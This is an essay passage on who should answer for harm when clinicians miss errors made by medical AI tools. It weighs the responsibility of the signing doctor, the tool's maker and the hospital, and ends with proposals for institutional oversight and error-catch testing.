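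The FDA's criteria determine which software counts as a device, and Article 14 covers how companies design it. Neither specifies who should be held responsible when a missed error harms a patient.

On one view, the clinician who signs the order should answer for it. Unlike the tool's maker, she can examine the patient, order a scan or ignore the tool. If someone else had to answer for her decisions, she would have less reason to check the tool's answers. Holding her responsible also gives the patient one identifiable person to hold to account.

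The opposing view is that the maker should be responsible for errors that review predictably misses. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024), in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, argue that clinicians' vigilance is an unreliable safeguard and suggest how to design better support for it. Christopher Myers, a Johns Hopkins professor, warns in Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) that AI assistance could impose "an immense, almost superhuman, burden on physicians". BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that US, European and World Health Organization recommendations all assign review to clinicians who are already at the limits of their time and attention.

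The maker can also measure the problem better. A doctor may notice only a few of a tool's errors in a year, but a company can test the tool on thousands of cases and plant errors to see how many clinicians catch. If clinicians miss 40% of them and the company sells the tool with the advice to "verify all answers", it knows that this safeguard will often fail.

Responsibility for an error depends largely on whether a reasonable check would have caught it. If a model recommends penicillin and the patient's penicillin allergy is on the same screen, the doctor should have noticed. If the model gives a false figure for a rare drug interaction and cites a real article that seems to support it, the model's maker bears more of the responsibility. Responsibility is harder to assign when the model omits a torn aorta from its list of possible diagnoses, because the doctor could have thought of it herself,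 but the answer gave her no reason to.

Makers of these tools could be required to publish how often clinicians catch each type of error in tests, and be held responsible for the types that most clinicians miss. This would give makers a reason to fix those errors. However, clinicians may be more alert in a test than on a busy ward, so the published rates could overstate how often they catch errors in practice.

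Hospitals bear some responsibility too. If a hospital buys a tool because it saves four minutes per question, then books more patients into those minutes, it has removed the time for checking. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a report, from a summit held by the medical journal JAMA, that calls for developers, clinicians, regulators and patients to share responsibility throughout a tool's life. This is sensible, but it doesn't settle who should compensate the family of a patient who died.

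A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, describes a proposal by a researcher named Green to replace oversight by individuals with oversight by institutions. An institution would have to justify using an AI system and evaluate it, and the decision would then face democratic review. A hospital's evaluation could include a trial that counts how many of the tool's errors its own doctors miss at their normal workload.
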